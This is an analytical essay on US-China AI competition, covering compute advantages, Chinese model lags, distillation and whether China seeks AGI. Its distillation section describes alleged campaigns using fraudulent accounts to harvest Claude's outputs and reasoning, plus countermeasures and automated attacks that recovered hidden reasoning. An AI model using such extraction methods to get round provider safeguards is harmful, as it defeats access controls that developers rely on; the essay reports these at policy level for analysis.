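A rough calculation suggests that an advantage in compute matters more when AI systems do the research. The AI Futures Project's figure that 1,000 times as many researchers would speed up progress 25 times implies that speed rises with the number of researchers to the power of about 0.47. Suppose that speed also rises with experimental compute to the power of 0.53, so that doubling both doubles the speed. If two companies have the same number of human researchers and one has ten times as much compute, that company progresses about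 3.4 times as fast (10^0.53). If AI systems do the research and the company with more compute can run ten times as many of them, it progresses ten times as fast. The exponents are assumptions that nobody has measured for this kind of research.

Some things would reduce the advantage American companies get from having more chips. AI models working as researchers might design better experiments and so need fewer of them, which would help a company short of chips. Chinese companies can use their own capable open-weight models for this work. Discoveries would also continue to leak from one company to another. But American companies can use their best models internally before releasing them, so their AI researchers may be better as well as more numerous.

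In April 2026 Ho thought the gains from AI research were perhaps noticeable but did not yet change the competition, though he expected them to change it within a few years. The same month, Chris McGuire suggested in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the gap might already be widening because American companies were using AI to build their next models. If this happens, efficiency will count for less than it did in 2025, even if the ratio of chips stays the same.

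### Chinese companies at the end of 2026

In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, its first model with a new design since R1. DeepSeek's own paper estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best American models. Investors hardly reacted. McGuire judged V4 the strongest Chinese model at the time, but only narrowly, with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 performing about as well on most public benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and was four to six months behind on most measures.

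McGuire favours tighter export controls, so his praise for V4's engineering carries some weight. He points to a new form of attention that lets the model handle a million tokens at a fraction of V3's running cost, and concludes that Chinese companies are largely keeping pace with the efficiency gains that American companies make in private. If scarcity had made Chinese companies much better at finding algorithms than American ones, the lag should have shrunk since 2023, unless the gap in compute had grown enough to cancel the gain. Ho tentatively thinks that neither the lag nor the compute gap has changed much.

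It is uncertain how much of V4's performance came from algorithms. American officials claim that DeepSeek trained it on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than any the United States then allowed to be sold to China. DeepSeek named its chips in the V3 paper but not in the V4 paper. If the officials are right, an analyst who estimated V4's compute from legal chip sales would guess too low and give Chinese algorithms too much credit.

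Efficiency has not solved the problem of serving customers either. DeepSeek priced V4 at no more than a quarter of what American competitors charged, according to Michael Horowitz, another of the Council's fellows. But the company admitted in April that it could not offer the larger version, V4 Pro, to most customers because it did not have enough chips.

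## How much does training on a rival's models shorten the path?

Ho expected distillation to help a company with few chips keep up more than any other method would. American companies accuse their Chinese competitors of doing it secretly and on a huge scale. How much distillation shortens a Chinese company's path depends on which parts of the Americans' work it can replace.

### How distillation saves compute

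*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) traces distillation to Google researchers, who developed it in 2015 for models that recognised images and speech. They trained a small model, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger one, the teacher, gave to each possible answer. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's written replies, so they have to train on those instead. Developers also distill their own models, as Google does to make its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models.

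*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains where a rival model's replies are useful in training. A developer first pre-trains a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The model then imitates good solutions to problems, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and finally learns by trial and error, as DeepSeek's R1 did. A stronger model can write material for the first two stages and grade the answers in the third. A simple program can check a sum, but only a very capable model can judge whether a large piece of software still works as intended after a rewrite in another programming language.

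Distillation saves the most compute in the trial-and-error stage of training, because the leader's use of compute has grown fastest there. According to the Hindustan Times, American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

Trial and error wastes a lot of compute while a model is still bad at a task. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem once in 200 attempts and generates 16 answers at a time, as R1 did. About 92 per cent of the groups will contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing from them. Now suppose the model is first trained on solutions written by a stronger one, and its success rate rises to one in four. About 99 per cent of the groups will contain a correct answer, so almost all the compute is useful. The company that built the stronger model had to get through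 the wasteful period without this help.

Training on a rival's models saves a company little on the parts of development that cost the leader little. It also saves little on ordinary internet text, which costs both companies about the same. A company cannot obtain a whole model by asking it questions. Toner told the senators that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, but that stealing a model outright means stealing the file that holds its parameters.

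### What the experiments found

DeepSeek tested the method by training several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own model, R1. Epoch AI compares the Qwen models' scores on the benchmarks AIME (an American school mathematics competition), MATH (an easier set of competition problems), and GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
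|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about seven points of its teacher on AIME, though it had nearly as many active parameters. The smallest scored 51 points below the teacher on AIME but only 13 below on MATH. Its 33.8 per cent on GPQA is poor, since guessing among the four choices would earn about 25 per cent.

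These scores don't show how much the students improved, since the Qwen models could already do some mathematics. The Hindustan Times reports that, in a study published in July 2026, a small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

Benchmarks like these overstate how well distillation works in general use. Ho found that a model trained without distillation would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to match the students on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. He distrusted the result because the saving differed so much between the two tests. Mathematics suits distillation because the problems are of a few familiar types and the developer can discard wrong solutions before training on the rest. Knowledge is harder to fit into a small model,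 and OpenAI's distilled "mini" models often do worse than the originals on tasks that depend on recalling facts.

Ho therefore looked at broader tests. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so Ho treats a sixfold saving as the most that distillation could have achieved. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although the smaller model probably has several times fewer parameters. Ho concludes from this "patchy" evidence that distillation can cut the compute a company needs several-fold.

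A teacher model's reasoning may matter less than American companies have assumed. They hide most of the steps their models work through before answering, because those steps contain information that the answers leave out. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes training copies of one student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and another saw only what a customer sees, including a summary of the reasoning. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After both had trained further, that student did better only when the two could use the most compute OpenAI tested, and the other student did better when they had less.

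### What American companies allege

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models without permission. Anthropic gave the first detailed figures in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax mainly targeted Claude's ability to write software and use tools.

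According to CNAS, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is far more than the roughly 4 billion that Epoch AI thinks were enough to distil R1. But in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's small share of the exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, V4. He thought the other two companies had made much broader use of Claude.

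Anthropic published much larger figures on 10 September. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million for Zhipu in June and July, a total of more than 180 million. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers Claude's replies.

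The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a company gained from them. Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the September total, but Chris McGuire, in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, thought Moonshot's Kimi K3 was probably the strongest Chinese model. DeepSeek's 12 million exchanges in July came three months after it released V4, so they can't explain how good V4 was. Some of the exchanges also had purposes other than collecting training data. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to build its training systems and research model design, which many customers do legitimately.

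These figures come from Anthropic's records. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by an American policy group that wants tougher action, calls them allegations that nobody has independently verified. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and other American agencies had accused six Chinese companies two days earlier, though much of what the agencies know about the use of Claude presumably comes from Anthropic.

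China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In July Moonshot denied making Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The same month, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific.

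Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) accuses the Americans of double standards. It points out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained well-known models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and that the American company Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Cursor example is weak, because Moonshot had published that model's parameters for others to build on. Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, is a closer parallel. Some of its early training data came from Kimi K2.5 and other models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

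The accusers also stand to gain. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to penalise the Chinese companies responsible and to close loopholes that give them access to advanced American chips. Both measures would weaken competitors that sell similar products for much less. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* points out that music publishers were suing Anthropic at the time for training Claude on their lyrics without a licence.

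Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its figures, but it doesn't make them false. The company expects its countermeasures to cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, and it would be unlikely to give that up over a problem it had invented. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into industry. In one paper from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for small Qwen models. The documents show that Chinese developers use the method, but they don't confirm the scale that Anthropic alleges.

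### How many months is it worth?

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP) expected Chinese companies to trail by 13 months and calculated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

In the conversion formula, 13 months correspond to IFP's 16-fold advantage in compute, so half as many correspond to its square root:

√16 = 4

On IFP's assumptions, distillation is therefore worth as much to a Chinese company as four times the compute. This agrees with Ho's "several-fold", but the two figures aren't fully independent, because IFP calibrated its estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, and Ho relied on them too. The result also depends on how fast American effective compute grows. If it grew fivefold a year, instead of the 13-fold that IFP's numbers imply, 6.5 months would correspond to a factor of about 2.4.

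Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, gives a slightly lower estimate. According to the Hindustan Times, researchers think Chinese models are three to six months behind, and Khan says the gap could almost double without distillation. That would mean distillation shortens the gap by nearly three to six months, equivalent to up to about 3.6 times the compute at IFP's growth rate.

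A rough calculation suggests that fourfold is on the high side if distillation saves compute only on reinforcement learning. A developer that skips a stage that uses a share *s* of its compute needs only 1 − *s* of the total, so its compute goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as far. Skipping a stage that uses half the compute gives a factor of two, and a factor of four would require a stage that uses three-quarters. Chinese companies also can't skip reinforcement learning entirely, because a model that has to act in many different settings still needs trial and error of its own. To reach fourfold, distillation would have to save compute elsewhere too, for instance on experiments to find out which training data work.

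The ChinaTalk writer thinks 6.5 months is too low for the total time a follower saves. He calls the wider effect "drafting", after the cyclist who rides behind another to meet less wind. Besides using techniques that others have proved, a follower can buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of what the leaders paid a few months before. He estimates that without drafting, Chinese companies would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

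Nobody can measure the effect directly. A proper experiment, according to CNAS, would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science and lag further behind on abstract puzzles. That could be because they copied the skills that are easiest to copy, or because Chinese companies put their limited compute into the skills that customers pay for.

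It is also hard to separate the effect of distillation from that of uncounted chips. McGuire reports that the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand as well as on data from American models.

Mirror imaging can also affect these estimates. CNAS suggests that Chinese companies depend on distillation partly because China has few counterparts to firms like Scale AI, which sell American developers training data written by experts. This may be right, but it treats the American way of getting data as the norm. Chinese companies might produce the same material in-house, and finding out would require evidence from China.

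One official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was only one factor among several. Toner thinks the available information doesn't show how important distillation is, but that it is unlikely to be the primary factor. She warned the senators against making policy as if Chinese progress rested only on theft. An official who did so would repeat the mistake of the Americans who thought the Soviets could not build a bomb without captured Germans and stolen plans.

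### Why copying closes the gap but does not reverse it

A student that learns only from its teacher's answers has nothing further to learn once it can do what the teacher does. The delay between the two also sets a minimum lag. If the leader keeps a new model to itself for *h* months before release, and the follower then needs *d* months to collect answers and train on them, then

follower's capability today ≤ leader's capability *h* + *d* months ago

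For example, if the leader uses a model privately for two months and the follower needs three months to train on it, the follower stays at least five months behind the leader's best internal model. Epoch AI found that the gap between released models never fell below four months. This fits the formula, but a shortage of chips could also keep Chinese companies a few months behind.

The limit applies only to copying. A student can beat its teachers on particular tasks if its developer trains it on answers from several of them and keeps only the correct ones. A company can also use distillation to get close to the frontier cheaply and then continue with its own trial and error. Ho thinks that only a company's own innovations can take it past the leaders, but that catching up first makes passing them easier. Soviet physicists copied an American design for their first bomb and then designed their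 own.

Some Chinese executives worry that copying will become a habit. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that the method would at best keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, which it can afford to do because it has other income. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* mentions another motive reported elsewhere, which was to avoid trouble with the White House. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, had raised the worry about copying in July 2024, before the American accusations against Alibaba and Moonshot. He said that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate as well as imitate.

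If distillation matters as much as IFP thinks, the speed of Chinese progress depends partly on how fast American companies release better models. A forecaster who extends the Chinese trend into a period when American companies slow down or hold models back would then overestimate Chinese progress. The ChinaTalk writer argues that if American companies kept each model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh material, so the true gap might hardly change.

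### The countermeasures of October 2026

Anthropic said on 12 October that new protections had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The company had restricted access to Claude's reasoning, trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract it, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It said the classifiers wrongly flagged fewer than one request in a thousand. Anthropic also began charging for some blocked requests, so that failed attempts cost money.

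OpenAI announced similar results in November. In its own tests, automated attacks recovered the hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Both companies measured their own defences. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic's figure is unaudited and covers only its own platform, so it would miss anyone who had switched to another provider. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the new protections.

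Even a 99 per cent cut might leave enough data to be useful. Lambert estimates that the three companies Anthropic accused in February had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. One per cent of that is 1.5 to 4 billion, not far short of what it took to distil R1. Matching a 2026 frontier model would probably take much more data. But Chinese companies still have whatever they collected before October, and they can learn from one another's open-weight models, so skills one company has copied can spread to the others.

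The new protections mainly hide reasoning, which may not be the most valuable part of a model's output for programming. When Claude works on a customer's software, the customer has to see the code it writes and the tools it uses. A Chinese company can run tests to find which code works, train on that, and continue with its own reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's experiment, the student without the hidden reasoning ended up ahead at most levels of compute, which suggests that this could work well. If so, cutting the stolen reasoning by 99 per cent would cut the benefit of distillation by much less.

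If distillation has helped Chinese models keep up, they should fall further behind without it, but this will take time to show. Even if Chinese models stopped improving altogether, the lag would grow by only one month each month. If losing American data halved their rate of progress, the lag would take 13 months to grow by the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation. Measurements from early 2027 will therefore be weak evidence of how much distillation helped.

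## Is China building AI for the same purposes as the United States?

Measuring a lag in months makes sense only if both sides have the same goal. The leading American AI companies are trying to build AGI, and most American talk of an "AI race" assumes that China is trying to build it first. Many people who study Chinese policy think this assumption is mirror imaging, because it attributes American aims to China.

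Kyle Chan, who follows Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, calls Chinese policymakers "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). He means that they value AI for improving factories, hospitals and schools, but don't share the American belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the goal. Selina Xu, who leads work on China and AI in Eric Schmidt's office, and Schmidt have argued that AGI distracts American companies while China pursues near-term uses, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

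Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three others, traces American fears of losing an AI race back to 2017, when China's State Council, its cabinet, set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon used the goal as an argument. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI war". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the race with China largely a fiction, on the grounds that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and the companies racing to AGI are mostly American ones racing each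 other.

David Edelman, a former White House cyber official, says in the Brookings podcast that Americans mostly use the race to justify policies after the fact. If he is right, mirror imaging is only part of the explanation. A lobbyist who warns of a Chinese sprint to AGI to win contracts may not believe it. But an official is mirror imaging if he believes the lobbyist because everyone he knows in the industry is racing. Edelman also thinks the idea of a race runs deeper in China's politics than in America's, so it would be wrong to conclude that Beijing isn't competing at all.

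### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

In August 2025, China's State Council set out the country's main AI policy, usually called AI Plus, in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). It encourages nearly every industry and part of society to adopt AI between 2025 and 2035. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), officials want smart devices and AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These targets concern how widely people use AI rather than how capable it is.

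The economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the Five-Year Plan that China adopted in March 2026, up from six in the previous plan. His count appears in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford project's collection of expert comments. The planners list uses in power grids, farming, schools, clinics and disaster relief, and want robots to work where labour is short or the job is dangerous.

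China's planners mention AGI in only part of one sentence. In Euclera's English translation, they promise to encourage work on several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI.

The Chinese term for "general AI", *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI in the American sense or AI that handles many different tasks. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, used it in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. A party newspaper then explained that it meant general-purpose rather than specialised AI, according to a 2025 ChinaTalk debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic about China's AGI ambitions. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a congressional commission on China, also takes the term to mean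 broadly capable AI.

The researcher Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks this reading no longer works. The planners discuss general-purpose large models separately, so she infers that they must mean something more by "general AI". This is plausible but not conclusive, since a general-purpose AI need not be a language model. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the sentence the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The consultancy suggests that the planners promised only to "explore" because they doubt that scaling is the only way to reach AGI, or don't want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea.

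Outsiders interpret such a brief mention of AGI according to their own beliefs about it. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on an internet forum, points out that the 140-page plan gives less than half a sentence to the most important invention in history. Its author concludes that the planners probably don't understand AGI. But an official who understood AGI and thought it was decades away would have written the same half-sentence.

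Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, reports a more careful use of the same kind of reasoning. At a 2025 CNAS event, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University said that if he were Xi Jinping, listening to what American companies claim about AI, he would find even a slight American lead nearly intolerable. Heuer's analysts reasoned about India the same way, but Krejsa had noticed that Beijing was not behaving as he would and was asking why. One possible answer is that Chinese leaders don't believe the American companies.

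### Money, free models and robots

Chinese companies spend far less on computing than American ones. Luong reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate of the Chinese figure is $98 billion, so the American total was about three and a half to nine times as large.

Chinese institutions also spread their money more widely. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, over five years for AI, but the money also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. It comes to $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, an American project to build data centres for OpenAI. China's industry ministry invited proposals on general AI in the same funding round as proposals on the metaverse and humanoid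 robots. The projects involved data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

Another difference is that most leading Chinese companies give away their models' parameters. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* estimates that about 70 per cent of the adapted models there are now based on Chinese ones. A company that expected its next model to give it a decisive lead would be unlikely to give that model away.

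But open weights also suit a company with few chips. When customers run a model on their own computers, the developer doesn't have to supply the compute. Charles Sun of Yale argues in DigiChina's forum that giving models away and competing on efficiency is simply rational when compute is scarce. The policy may not last. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese developers said the government was not pressing them to close their models, while press reports said it was considering limits on exporting the best ones.

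Low prices are weaker evidence of China's aims. In January 2026 Moonshot charged $1.20 per million tokens for Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI charged $4.81 for GPT-5.2, although the two models had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. Chinese companies might charge so little because they want everyone to use AI, but Luong gives the more ordinary reason that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software.

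Robots are the clearest sign that the two countries have different priorities. Chinese factories had 2,027,200 robots in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan told Congress that robots and other machines that use AI in the physical world are a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. China already makes the batteries, sensors and motors that robots need, so it would have good reason to build them whatever it thought about AGI.

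### Reaching AGI through the physical world

American companies mostly expect to reach AGI through software. They scale language models, use them to write code and run experiments, and use the results to build better models. If AI systems could do all of this without people, the result would be recursive self-improvement. Every step happens inside computers, so it could go very fast, and the company with the most chips would have a large advantage.

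Many Chinese scientists and founders doubt that language and code are enough. They expect general intelligence to require embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a robot or another machine and learns from what happens. Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, describes the process roughly like this:

1. Developers build a "brain" that can handle language and images and make judgments about physical things.
2. They add a world model, which predicts what will happen next in a scene, much as a language model predicts the next word.
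3. They connect the system to a body, and it acts.
4. The result serves as a reward or penalty, the system adjusts its model, and it tries again.

Suppose a robot tries to lift a wet glass. Its world model predicts that the glass will stay in its grip, but the glass slips, and the robot learns something about wet glass that it might never have found in text. Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, similarly argues that an AI trained on a fixed collection of human writing, however large, can't go beyond what people have already expressed.

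This method depends less on chips and more on robots. If 1,000 robots each attempt a one-minute task for 20 hours a day, they make 1.2 million attempts a day. To double that, the developer needs another 1,000 robots and space for them. Doubling a language model's attempts at programming problems takes only more chips. Simulation can replace some physical attempts, but it leaves out many of the details that make the real world difficult.

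The idea has prominent supporters in China. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began working on embodied AI there in the 1980s, expects AI to progress from talking with people to acting in virtual worlds and then in the physical one. Officials in Wuhan also plan to advance general AI by exposing it to real-world problems, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

But China has no single theory of AI development. DeepSeek has bet on mathematics and code, natural language, and models that take in several kinds of input, and has shown no clear interest in robots. Z.ai still focuses on programming agents. Andrew Yao, one of China's most celebrated computer scientists, considers embodied AI crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation. American companies such as Google DeepMind are also working on robots and world models.

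Qian suspects that each country's theory of AGI reflects what it already has. China has factories but is short of chips, so its scientists have good reason to hope that physical experience will matter most. The United States has chips and fewer factories, and its companies expect software to decide the outcome. If she is right, American circumstances make it attractive to assume that everyone must take the software route, just as cordite shaped the assumptions of British rocket engineers. The Chinese theory isn't necessarily correct either, since nobody has yet reached AGI by either route.

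### Evidence that China wants AGI too

Several Chinese founders name AGI as their goal. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's legendary retreat in the 1930s. Wu has called AGI Alibaba's ultimate goal, for a commercial reason. Wages make up half of the world's economic output, he says, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry.

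Founders have an interest in talking this way, and Zhang Peng described his loop shortly before Z.ai sold shares to the public. But American founders also raise money by promising AGI, and few analysts treat that as a reason to think they don't want it. Other Chinese executives are openly doubtful. Robin Li of Baidu has said that nobody yet knows how to reach AGI, and Ren Zhengfei of Huawei contrasts China's practical problems with the American interest in superhuman intelligence.

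Some Chinese AI researchers also feel they are in a race. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post that spread widely in China. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu expected AI to match his own skills within a year but felt he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same systems anyway. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI with the most advanced AI and wanted DeepSeek to make it cheap and open. His reasoning closely resembles the American argument for racing China, though one researcher's blog post is weak evidence of what the government wants.

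Beijing's interest in AGI has grown since 2023. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak to strong AI. That April another scientist, Zheng Nanning, briefed Xi and the rest of the Politburo. In Zheng's view, AGI must be able to cope with physical surroundings and people, not only process data. The Five-Year Plan followed a year later, and the technologies it lists closely match those Chinese AI scientists had been recommending. The planners also promised to study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A country that only wanted to use AI in clinics and on farms might not need such clusters, though it could use them to serve a very large number of customers.

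None of this shows that Beijing is hurrying. In its 2025 debate, ChinaTalk declared the sceptic the winner, mainly because it found no evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon and no national project to build it. More than a year later, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still found that China was not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The growing interest means this may change.

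### Choice or constraint?

China may concentrate on AI applications because its leaders think they are worth more than AGI, or because it lacks the resources for the American approach. The difference matters to an analyst because a constraint can disappear. If Chinese companies lack only chips, their aims will look much more like those of American companies once Huawei can make enough chips.

Chan is the best-known advocate of the view that China's aims for AI differ from those of the United States, but even he doesn't claim that China chose them freely. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he says that Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and physical uses partly from necessity and partly because of policy. Luong calls the question open.

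Chinese executives mostly describe being constrained by a shortage of compute. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba compared American and Chinese compute and put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that executives there said the shortage forced them to put their resources into current projects. They would be unlikely to call this a problem if they had no interest in frontier AI.

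The spending gap doesn't show whether Chinese companies want AGI, because their spending would be low either if they didn't want it or if they wanted it but couldn't buy the chips. The useful evidence comes from situations in which the two explanations predict different behavior.

| Situation | Expected if China prefers applications | Expected if it only lacks chips | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
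| Policy before the 2022 chip controls | Aimed at applications | Aimed at the frontier | Mostly applications |
| Chips already in China | Spread among many uses | Pooled for large training runs | Spread thinly in 2024 |
| Washington allows sales of better chips | Little eagerness to buy | Large purchases | Beijing limited imports, while companies kept seeking chips |
| Chinese factories make more chips | Most go to customers and industry | Most go to training and research | Not yet known |

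China's early AI policies are weaker evidence of its purposes than they seem. In 2017, five years before Washington restricted chip sales, Beijing was promoting AI in manufacturing, health care and public administration. But language models were then at an early stage, and few governments were thinking about AGI.

China's use of the chips it has is better evidence of choice. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. Instead, companies and local governments spread them across many small data centres and left many idle. Some of this was probably waste rather than policy, because local officials competed to build data centres whether or not anyone needed them, and the new plan tries to stop them. Either way, nobody with the power to pool the chips for one large training run had done so.

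Beijing's response to the offer of better chips is harder to interpret. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the chips China could previously buy, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would have wanted the H200s, but Beijing might give them up if it expects a long contest and wants to depend less on Washington. Chan says China does have something like a Manhattan Project, but for making chips, which it needs for phones, cars and weapons as well as AI.

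The evidence suggests that Chinese officials and companies have different motives. Officials seem to have chosen to focus on applications, and would probably keep favouring them for some time even if chips became plentiful. The companies at the frontier want to build much larger models but say they can't. Asking whether "China" is racing to AGI hides this difference. Asking about "America" hides a similar one, because Washington's AI plan is largely about spreading the use of AI, while a few companies want AGI most.

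### What each view can miss

An analyst who watches only the most advanced models will overlook what Chinese companies do with models that are good enough, much as the American estimators who predicted a bomber gap underestimated the Soviet forces aimed at Europe. The analyst can't tell from scores on the hardest tests whether a slightly weaker model is running in thousands of factories.

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, suggests in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that analysts think of a lead as a set of tasks a user can do with one country's models but not the other's. American models lead on some very difficult tasks. Chinese models lead wherever a user needs good performance and has to run the model on his own computers, for example because he can't send his data abroad. The Chinese lead can't be measured in months.

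Luong argues that American export controls limit the chips available for training frontier models, but do little to stop Chinese factories from collecting data from the robots and AI systems they already use. If that data improves the next generation of industrial AI, China could gain an advantage that Washington isn't trying to prevent. So far this is a prediction. Most factory robots repeat fixed movements and don't learn anything, so the number of robots in China is a poor measure of how much useful data its factories collect.

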